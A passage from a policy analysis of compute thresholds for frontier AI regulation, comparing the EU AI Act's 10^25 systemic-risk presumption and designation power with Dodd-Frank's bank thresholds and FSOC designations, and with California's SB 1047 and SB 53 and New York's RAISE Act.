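The EU's AI Act also has two levels of duties, but which level applies depends on the model's abilities rather than its developer's revenue. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

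The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Since August 2024, the Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to change that figure without new legislation. There is no sign that it had done so by December 2026.

### A capability test with a number attached

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, works in this order:

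1. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which officials can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools.
2. If training the model took more than 10^25 operations in total, the law presumes that it has those capabilities.
3. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

Recital 111, part of the act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward the training-compute total, so a developer can't stay below 10^25 by moving work out of the main training run.

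The definition compares models with each other, so the standard rises whenever a developer releases a better model, but the 10^25 figure stays the same. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, think the drafters probably chose 10^25 to cover the leading models of the time. A model trained today with 2 × 10^25 operations would use about a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch's list. It probably wouldn't match today's leading models, but the law would still presume that it does.

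### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. According to Recital 112, developers will often know this before training ends. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can usually be certain that its model will meet the test one to three weeks before the main training run begins. They recommend a first notice once the developer has allocated the compute, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final.

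A provider can argue that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk, but the provider has to prove it. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them, and the heavier duties apply. The Commission's guidelines call for evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

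For example, a company that had trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations could show that it scored far below the leading models on a range of tests. But a company that gives notice before training has no scores yet, so it would have to rely on forecasts or its earlier models' results. The word "exceptionally" also implies that most models above the threshold belong there. If 10^25 becomes so outdated that most models above it don't belong there, the Commission will have to exempt them one at a time, which would take far more work than amending the threshold.

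The system relies on providers to report their own compute. If the Commission learns of a model that a provider should have reported, it can designate the model itself. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that The Future Society and two other civil society groups wrote an open letter urging EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including those about compute. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute.

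Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets. Neither a list nor the number of notifications appears to be public yet, and outside estimates vary too widely to be a good substitute. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. Epoch had listed 33 by mid-2025. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the legal news service MLex, wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

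### How the Commission can move the figure

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a statutory duty, but the act sets no date for a review and leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary.

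The provision allows the Commission to raise or lower the figure, and sets no maximum or minimum. Its two examples can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because the leading developers can then carry out larger runs, and matching them takes more operations.

The definition of high-impact capabilities seems to support raising the figure. If every developer adopts a better algorithm, the leaders improve too, and a small model is no closer to matching them. Lowering the figure would make more sense if smaller developers found efficient methods that the leaders lacked, or if the act covered every model above a fixed level of danger. Under a fixed level, a dangerous model could remain covered long after better models had overtaken it.

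The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators to the compute figure, which gives it some room to respond if compute no longer indicates how capable a model is. Commerce did not have that option with MTOPS. The Commission has said that it could introduce additional compute thresholds as well as adjust the existing one. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants a third level of duties for models that pose severe systemic risk. The Commission could probably set a threshold for that level, but it has no power under Article 51(3) to create the new duties, which would require legislation.

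To change the figure, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a measure that amends part of a law under a power that the law itself grants. The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by the member states.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, which represents national governments.
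3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new figure takes effect. It can take effect sooner if both say that they won't object.

A new figure notified by the Commission on 1 February 2027 could take effect at the start of May, or at the start of August if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. An objection from either would stop it. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although figures already in force would remain valid. Otherwise, the power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically, unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the period ends.

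### The advice to raise the threshold to 10^26

According to the European Commission (2025), its science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned six outside studies on general-purpose models, which also informed the guidelines for providers. Erben and colleagues wrote the study on compute, which does not represent the Commission's position. One of them, Lennart Heim, wrote the earlier paper on compute thresholds with Koessler.

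It recommends raising the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The aim would be to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for officials to examine properly. When smaller models catch up, the paper generally recommends using other legal tools first, such as designation, because lowering the threshold would also bring in many old models.

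A threshold of 10^26 would meet that aim only briefly. Epoch's median projection is that more than 20 models will exceed it by the start of 2027. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and setting it high enough each time to allow for growth until the next review. If the Commission started at 10^26 and doubled the threshold at each review to keep pace with frontier compute, it would reach 1.6 × 10^27 after two years.

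Article 97's procedure would be slow for reviews that frequent. Parliament and the Council can take three to six months to consider a change, and the Commission needs time before that to consult experts and draft the act. If they took the full six months, a new threshold would take effect just as the next review was due. Clinton's MTOPS increases faced a similar delay when Congress required a 180-day wait. The Commission could reduce the problem by publishing the range in which it expects to set later thresholds. Erben and colleagues recommend this so that developers can plan training runs lasting two to six months.

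The study also considers setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run is Grok 4's, the threshold would be five times the current EU figure. The study warns that a company could influence this kind of threshold by disclosing its compute strategically. It favors having a permanent expert body follow the technology and recommend updates, although developers would then find it harder to predict when the threshold might change.

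The recommended threshold of 10^26 would probably have missed GPT-5, which is a good reason to be cautious about it. The Commission could still have designated GPT-5, and Erben and colleagues accept an imperfect threshold partly because the Commission has that power. But designation requires officials to find the model and justify a decision, while the present threshold puts the burden on the provider.

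The paper acknowledges that compute thresholds could fail altogether if developers kept improving old base models through post-training that uses little compute. In 2025 it reported no evidence of this. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may be an early example, depending on how much compute its extra post-training took.

### Why the figure was still 10^25 in late 2026

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revised threshold and a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the threshold separate from a wider effort to simplify the EU's digital laws.

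*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect proxy for now and describes it as more reliable than the quantity of training data. It calls for a capabilities-based alternative but acknowledges that benchmarks alone give too little legal certainty, because models quickly master them and developers keep replacing them.

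In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to rules on the criteria for designating models, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. These priorities fit together poorly if the Commission intends to raise the threshold, because it would then rely more on designation to catch models the threshold missed. The Commission can still designate models using the criteria already in the act.

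By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a new figure, and in May its website described the threshold as "currently under review". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended other parts of the act but left Article 51 unchanged. The Commission's online copy of the article still gave 10^25 in late November.

This delay is much shorter than the half-century for which the Treasury has left its cash reporting threshold at $10,000. The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, so an outdated threshold has had little time to cause harm. Still, the Commission had a duty to keep the figure current, and it had expert advice and support from two large member states. It apparently never reached the stage at which Parliament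 or the Council could object, so the objection procedure can't explain the delay. Competing work and uncertainty about what the threshold is for are more likely explanations.

### What Congress could copy

Congress could not give either of its chambers the power to block a new threshold, as Parliament and the Council can. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision of immigration law that let one chamber overturn the Attorney General's decision to suspend a deportation. The Court held that such a vote is a legislative act because it changes people's legal rights, so it must pass both chambers and go to the President. By the same reasoning, Congress cannot reserve a veto over a compute threshold for one chamber, a committee, or even both chambers acting without the President. *Chadha* concerns the federal Constitution, and state constitutions have their own rules.

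Congress has two close substitutes. It can delay a new threshold for a fixed period after the agency gives notice, as it did for MTOPS, or require a joint resolution before the threshold takes effect, as S. 2938 would.

| Procedure | If legislators do nothing | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | New figure takes effect | Parliament or Council, acting alone |
| US notice and waiting period | New figure takes effect | Both chambers and the President |
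| US joint resolution of approval | Old figure stays | Either chamber, or the President |

In the last two rows, two-thirds of both chambers could override the President's veto.

A waiting period keeps the threshold easier to update but gives Congress little control. To block a change, both chambers would have to pass a resolution that the President would probably veto, since the agency works for the President. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already gives Congress a fast procedure for passing such resolutions against most agency rules. That law also bars an agency from reissuing a rejected rule in substantially the same form without new legislation, so a successful objection could make the old threshold hard to change.

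A joint resolution of approval gives Congress much more control, but either chamber could block the update by not voting on it. The process is close to ordinary legislation, except that an agency writes the first draft.

Congress could get some of the control that EU legislators have over the Commission by making the agency's power to change the threshold expire after, say, five years unless Congress renewed it. Legislators could then end the power by doing nothing, with no bill for the president to veto. The Commission's power, by contrast, continues unless Parliament or the Council objects. The US statute would need to specify whether the agency's last threshold stayed in force after the power expired or the original one returned.

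*Chadha* does not prevent Congress from creating a rebuttable presumption. A US law could presume that a model above 10^26 operations needs oversight and let its developer prove otherwise, which would reduce the harm from a threshold that covers too many models. After *Loper Bright*, Congress would have to give the agency explicit authority to decide what proof is sufficient, or courts might decide for themselves. The right to rebut would be of little use if the law required only a short report, because, as with banks' exemptions from cash reporting, a developer could easily spend more on proving its model harmless than on reporting it. It is more useful in a law like the EU's, where avoiding the heavier duties could save a provider far more than it spends on making its case.

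## Dodd-Frank bank thresholds and the designation of firms and models below the line

The EU's combination of a numeric threshold and a power to designate has an older American counterpart in the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The act put every bank holding company (a company that owns banks) with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, and it let a council of regulators add other financial firms one at a time. Congress took eight years to change the $50 billion threshold. The council designated four firms, and by the end of 2018 none was still covered.

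### The $50 billion line

The stricter rules include stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession, and a plan for winding the bank down if it fails. Congress wanted them for banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system, and it used size as a proxy for that danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, published in December 2017, says many economists worry more about how complex a bank is and how many other firms depend on it, but size is easier to measure and roughly correlates with both. The report found no natural cut-off near $50 billion or anywhere else, because each bank is only slightly larger than the next.

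Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, gave the Senate an example of how a bank's size can be a poor guide to its complexity. The Fed's group of the most complex firms included two banks that mainly process payments and hold securities for others, but left out three banks with larger balance sheets (Tarullo 2015, *Application of Enhanced Prudential Standards to Bank Holding Companies*). He also thought that stress tests placed a considerable burden on banks with $60 billion or $70 billion in assets, for only modest benefits.

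The advocacy group Better Markets defended the line in *Everything You Need To Know About the $50 Billion Threshold* (2016), pointing out that it covered only 36 of about 6,500 banks. That is a fair answer to the claim that the law burdened ordinary community banks, but it doesn't address Tarullo's point about the banks just above the line.

### A power to raise the line that regulators left unused

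Section 165(a)(2) of the act let the Federal Reserve raise the line itself for certain standards if the Financial Stability Oversight Council recommended it. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, which brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators. According to the U.S. Code, the power originally covered winding-down plans, limits on lending to any one company, public disclosures, short-term debt, and contingent capital (debt that turns into shares in a crisis). It did not cover stress tests, the requirement that worried Tarullo most, and regulators could not use it to lower the line.

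Around the start of 2015, American Banker reported that the Council had not seriously considered recommending an increase, although Tarullo and the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, had both questioned the figure. A person familiar with the Council's discussions said regulators were still writing the rules the act required. A former Fed lawyer suspected regulators would rather let Congress choose the threshold, since any new line creates winners and losers. Barney Frank, who co-wrote the act, also preferred legislation and thought the $50 billion threshold should at least be indexed. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew later told American Banker that Council officials had talked about a higher line, but he emphasised adjusting the rules to each bank's size.

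The law let the agency raise the threshold but not lower it, and only with a second body's approval. The threshold still went out of date, even though many of the officials involved agreed that it should rise. Part of the reason is that the power covered only some standards, so using it would have left a $60 billion bank with its most expensive duty.

### The 2018 change

Congress raised the asset threshold to $250 billion in 2018. The current U.S. Code section, *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, also lets the Federal Reserve apply any of the standards to a bank with $100 billion or more, by rule or by an order to a single bank. The Fed can do so only if it finds that this would protect either financial stability or the bank's soundness. The table applies the new thresholds to the 38 institutions on the Congressional Research Service's December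 2017 list, which gives their assets as of 30 June 2017.

| Assets | Institutions | Position after the 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion or more | 12 | Stricter standards apply automatically |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | 21 | Stress tests continue; Fed may add other standards |
| $50 billion to $100 billion | 5 | Exempt, except for a risk committee |

The act also kept automatic coverage for banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system, whatever their size.

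The increase was far larger than indexing would have produced. American economic output grew by a little over a third between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold tied to it would have reached nearly $70 billion. Congress went further because it had changed its mind about which banks needed close supervision.

Some House members had wanted to drop the $50 billion threshold. The House Financial Services Committee reported on H.R. 1309, which would have let the Council decide bank by bank which ones to cover. Every bank above $50 billion would have remained covered for the first year. The Congressional Research Service warned that banks might challenge the Council's decisions in court, as non-bank firms had.

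### The dispute after Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. That was well above the original $50 billion threshold but below the $250 billion threshold Congress set in 2018, in the range where the Fed had discretion to apply stricter standards.

Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review that April. He first blamed the bank's managers, calling the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement", and then the Fed's supervisors, who had been slow to see the bank's weaknesses and make it fix them. He also blamed a less assertive style of supervision and the looser rules that the Fed had adopted in 2019 to carry out the 2018 act. The review estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, which would have forced it to act sooner. Barr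 conceded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure.

Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, disagreed about the rules and attributed the failure to poor management and supervision. She also objected that the review was the work of one board member, whose colleagues had not reviewed it before publication. Supporters of the 2018 act could add that it let the Fed apply all the stricter standards to this bank.

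That last point is correct, but the 2018 act is still partly to blame. Before 2018, section 165 said that the Fed "may" treat banks differently according to their risk. The act changed this to "shall", so Congress was telling the Fed to go easier on some banks as well as permitting it to be strict. Three years earlier, Tarullo had argued that mandatory thresholds protect against officials becoming lax as memories of a crisis fade, and that any higher line should leave agencies free to act below it. Congress left the Fed free to act below the higher line but no longer required it to, and the Fed did not act in time.

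This is a reason to be careful about raising an AI law's compute threshold on the promise that an agency can still cover individual models below the new line. The agency has to notice the model and be willing to impose duties that the legislature has just decided most such models don't need.

### How the Council designates a firm

Banks were only part of the problem in 2008, so Congress also gave the Council power over non-bank firms such as insurers. The U.S. Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011), which codifies section 113 of the act, lets the Council put a firm under Federal Reserve supervision if the firm's financial distress or activities could threaten U.S. financial stability. The law lists factors to consider, including how much the firm has borrowed, its links to other large firms, its importance as a lender and how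 closely other regulators already watch it. The list ends with any other risk-related factors that the Council "deems appropriate".

The steps are:

1. At least two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury Secretary. With all ten seats filled, that means seven votes.
2. The Council sends the firm a written notice explaining the proposed designation.
3. The firm has 30 days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within another 30. The hearing is in writing unless the Council allows oral argument.
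4. The Council decides within 60 days of the hearing and gives its reasons.
5. The firm has 30 days to sue. A court may cancel the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means badly reasoned or unsupported by the evidence.

The steps from notice to decision can therefore take 120 days. In an emergency, the Council can skip them by a two-thirds vote, but it must tell the firm within 24 hours and allow a hearing afterwards. The Council must also re-examine every designation at least once a year.

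### What became of the four firms

A private database listed 43 American non-bank financial firms with assets above $50 billion in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Council had designated four.

| Firm | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council withdrew it |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council withdrew it after the firm sold most of its business |
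| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council withdrew it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Federal court cancelled it |

GE Capital's case is the most encouraging for designation, because the firm became much smaller and safer and the Council then released it. But even in late 2017 the Federal Reserve had not issued most of the rules that designated firms were supposed to follow, so for years these firms were labeled dangerous with little guidance on what to do.

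The insurer MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for it in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). She found two main faults:

- The Council's own 2012 guidance said that it would assess how vulnerable a firm was to financial distress. In MetLife's case it assumed the distress and examined only the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach.
- The Council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The judge held that it had to, because Congress had told it to weigh "appropriate" factors. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court had read the phrase "appropriate and necessary" as requiring an agency to consider cost.

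The government dropped its appeal in January 2018. The ruling came from a district court, so it doesn't bind other courts. But an AI developer could use its reasoning to challenge a designation, by arguing that the agency had ignored its own published method or the costs.

### Four versions of the guidance

The Council has repeatedly changed how it intends to use the power, while section 113's test has stayed the same. Under its 2019 guidance, the Council had to address risky activities through existing regulators first and could designate a firm only if that failed. It also had to analyze costs and benefits and estimate how likely the firm was to get into trouble. The 2023 guidance removed all three requirements, and in March 2026 the Council proposed restoring them (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes the cost-benefit and likelihood requirements as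 consistent with the MetLife ruling.

The proposal would also raise the standard of harm. Under the 2023 approach, a threat had to be able to "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy, but the new version would require a threat of "severe damage" to the broader economy. Before designating a firm, the Council would identify steps that the firm or its regulators could take to remove the danger, generally within 180 days, according to *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. With the 120 days in the statute, the total is about ten months.

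Jonathan Gould, who worked on MetLife's lawsuit as a private lawyer, now sits on the Council as Comptroller of the Currency. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that he welcomed the proposal and said a cost-benefit analysis would help show whether bank-like regulation would reduce the risk. In July the Council was still working on a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026).

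A designation power therefore gives less certainty than its statutory text suggests. New officials can make designation easier or nearly impossible by rewriting the guidance. If a legislature wants the power to survive a change of administration, it should put the test for designation and the treatment of costs in the statute.

### Designating a model under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission designate models below 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

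Annex XIII of the act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
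- the number of registered end users.

The Commission can amend this list by delegated act, as it can the compute figure. Several of the criteria measure what went into a model, so a small, efficient model scores low on them however capable it is. Such a model also has few users when it is new, so the Commission would have to base an early designation mainly on tests.

The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, though in an urgent case the Commission can act before the provider responds. After a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. Unlike the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, the Commission does not have to review each designation every year.

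No designation of a model below the threshold appears to be public. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so the lack of public designations is little evidence of how well the mechanism works.

### A distilled model that matches a larger one

Suppose a developer distils a model from one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The new model performs about as well but takes 3 × 10^24 operations, about one sixty-seventh as many, including those used to generate the larger model's answers. That is 30% of the EU threshold and 3% of the American one, so a US law with only a compute threshold would miss the new model. The question is what a designation clause would have to include to cover it.

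The agency would first have to show that the two models match in capability. It should test both with the same tools and the same amount of computing power to answer, since a reasoning model does better with more. It should also include tests the developer has not seen, because a distilled model may perform about as well as its teacher on familiar questions but worse on new ones.

Even a careful test leaves doubt about whether a distilled model matches a larger one. Suppose the larger model solves 120 of 200 hacking tasks (60%) and the distilled model solves 114 (57%). If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the distilled model could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 7 points better. With 800 tasks and the same success rates, the range narrows to between 8 points worse and 2 points better. If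 the law defined a match as being no more than 10 points worse, only the larger test would support a designation. If the law said only "equivalent capabilities", a court would have to decide what counts as a match.

With section 113's time limits, the case could run like this:

1. On 1 March the developer releases the model, and the agency starts testing it.
2. On 1 April the agency sends its results and a notice of proposed designation.
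3. By 1 May the developer asks for a hearing, which takes place by 31 May.
4. By 30 July the agency makes its decision.
5. By 29 August the developer must sue or accept the result.

A model may have successors within five months. Epoch estimates that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, which suggests how quickly the comparison could become outdated. A lawsuit would take longer than five months. MetLife waited more than 15 months from its designation to the judgment.

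The Council's procedure suits a decision that can change how much capital a company must hold. A duty to report needs less procedure, since reporting on one model would cost about $67,000 a year on the assumptions used earlier for the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal. A legislature could let a single official designate a model after giving the developer ten working days to respond. The reporting duty would start immediately, with a fuller hearing available afterwards. The duty should continue during any lawsuit, as MetLife's designation did. A designation that led to audits or restrictions on release would justify the Council's longer procedure.

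The clause should also apply the designation to the model and its later versions, not to the company. Under the state laws, training one model above 10^26 operations makes the company a frontier developer. If designation worked the same way, one efficient model could bring a small company's other products under the law. The designation should expire after a year unless the agency renews it, because a model that is exceptional now may be ordinary by then.

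Designating an open-weight model after its release can't remove the copies already in circulation. The agency can still require the developer to report how it built the model and what the model can do, but a foreign developer with no business in the United States could ignore that requirement.

### How an agency would find the model

An agency can designate only what it knows about, and the developer in this example has no duty to report. The U.S. Code's *Council authority* solves this problem for the Council. Through the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, the Council can require reports from any bank holding company or non-bank financial firm to find out whether that firm is a threat. If the reports don't settle the question, it can ask the Federal Reserve to examine an American non-bank firm for that purpose alone. The Council must keep what it collects confidential and, whenever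 possible, use information other regulators already hold.

The EU gets a similar result because most providers of models below its threshold must still keep technical documentation, which the Commission can request. A US law that begins at 10^26 has no duties for models below that line, so Congress would have to add lighter ones or give an agency the power to demand information.

For released models, the agency could start with public evidence. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 shows that the government can test an open-weight model without the developer's help. The agency could also ask companies that already report to mention signs of large-scale distillation, such as a customer who sends millions of systematic questions. These companies have a commercial reason to accuse competitors, so the agency would need to check their claims itself.

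A model that a company uses only internally is much harder to find. An employee might reveal it, or a cloud provider might notice unusual activity, but 3 × 10^24 operations is a small job by current standards. 1,000 H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would finish it in about three months. A designation clause is therefore mainly useful for models that outsiders can already use.

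### No equivalent in US frontier AI laws

No US frontier AI law or bill appears to explicitly let an agency designate a named model below the threshold. The closest provision is the Secretary's power to rewrite the definitions in the AI Kill Switch Act, but that would require a rulemaking, possibly to cover a single model. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise the threshold cannot be used to cover a model that is already below it.

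New York's legislature tried an automatic rule instead. The RAISE Act it passed in 2025, before the state switched to California's definition, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Coverage therefore depended on the price of computing. At the useful speed assumed earlier, the model in the example would cost $6.25 million at $3 per H100 chip-hour, which is above the threshold, but only about $3.1 million at $1.50. The state would also have had to prove that the developer used distillation, which outsiders have been unable to confirm for GLM-5.2. Designation avoids both problems because the agency has to show only what the model can do.

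## California, New York and Illinois: a fixed figure with advice to the legislature

California's SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the bill's compute threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Early drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, but legislators removed it before the bill became law in 2025. A state department now recommends changes, but only the Legislature can make them.

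### How SB 1047's definition changed

An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform similarly on common benchmarks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The May 2024 version defined similar performance by what 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024. Adding the year fixed the level of ability, so the bill would have covered models trained with less and less compute as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the bill would have covered models trained with about 1.2 × 10^24 operations by 2028.

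The clause guarded against covering too few models. To limit the burden, the bill let developers claim an exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, when there was nothing to test.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics also feared the performance clause would eventually cover small models. In June the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the clause with a requirement that the compute also cost more than $100 million, which guarded against covering too many models.

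The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, objected that the law would now weaken over time instead of getting stronger. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the cost test would set the real threshold, and the amount of compute needed to reach it would rise as compute got cheaper. The post predicted that this would probably begin in 2024, which was too early, at least for the H100 chip. At the $3 per chip-hour used earlier, 10^26 operations still cost about $208 million in mid-2026. But the post was right that the compute threshold would eventually rise, and the bill made this slightly worse by also raising the $100 million each year with consumer prices.

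### What the agency could have changed

The final text of AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required California's Government Operations Agency to set a new compute figure by 1 January 2027 and every year after. If the agency missed the first deadline, 10^26 would remain in force until it adopted a regulation. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous, any federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. A nine-member board, including experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, had to approve each regulation.

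The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which had proposed the power, thought the figure might need to be lowered or raised. Models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause great harm, or models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless, and officials would waste time on them while much larger models existed.

The committee was even less sure about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The bill treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times fewer. The committee warned that the leak might be unreliable, but so large a gap suggests a developer could make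 a safe model dangerous with far less than 3 × 10^25 operations.

In practice, the agency could not have lowered the main threshold very far. If it had reduced the figure to 10^25 operations, a training run of that size would have cost about $21 million at $3 per chip-hour, too little to meet the law's cost test. At that price, the smallest model the agency could have covered would have taken about 4.8 × 10^25 operations, roughly half the original figure. It could have raised the figure without any such limit. The agency therefore had something close to a power only to raise the threshold, although the bill didn't describe it that way. The committee accepted that the Legislature might have to change the cost test if 10^26 models became both cheap and dangerous.

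| Version | Coverage | Who could change the compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Above 10^26, or as capable as a 10^26 model of 2024 | Legislature |
| SB 1047, final text | Above 10^26 and above $100 million | State agency, from 2027 |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 | Attorney General, from 2027 |
| SB 53, enacted | The same, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Legislature, after yearly advice |

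### From the Attorney General to the Department of Technology

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law about only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not object to an agency setting the figure, and he wanted any framework to keep pace with the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group he then convened, similarly recommended having ways to update thresholds and to replace the metrics altogether, which either an agency or a legislature could do.

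An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" by regulation every year from 2027, and would have allowed definitions based on models' capabilities or developers' resources instead of compute, according to a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). As in SB 1047, the threshold of 10^26 operations would have applied until the Attorney General adopted a regulation.

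This delegation was also limited. The Attorney General could not add developers with fewer resources or those significantly behind the frontier, even if he found they posed a substantial catastrophic risk. He had to send the Legislature a proposal for dealing with them and wait for a new law.

Legislators removed the power before the final votes. The committee's September analysis lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't include who objected to the power or why. The opponents' letter in the analysis is about the amended bill, so it covers other complaints, such as the treatment of small developers.

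One possible objection is that the Attorney General would have both decided which companies the law covered and sued those that broke it. In 2024 the committee had proposed a board to supervise SB 1047's regulator, partly because that regulator would have had both kinds of power. The July version of SB 53 had no such board.

### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 counts later rounds of training toward the 10^26 figure. Its $500 million revenue threshold, which separates "large frontier developers" from other frontier developers, applies to the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue.

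All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new frontier model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

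For example, a company with a model trained using 2 × 10^26 operations and revenue of $80 million in 2026 has only the lighter duties in 2027. If its revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, the full duties apply from 2028, even if the model hasn't changed.

### What section 22757.14 tells the Department to do

California's Department of Technology, which oversees the state's own computer projects, must review all three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The text in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives it a goal for each:

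- "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers who are themselves at the frontier.
- "Large frontier developer" should apply to frontier developers with ample resources.

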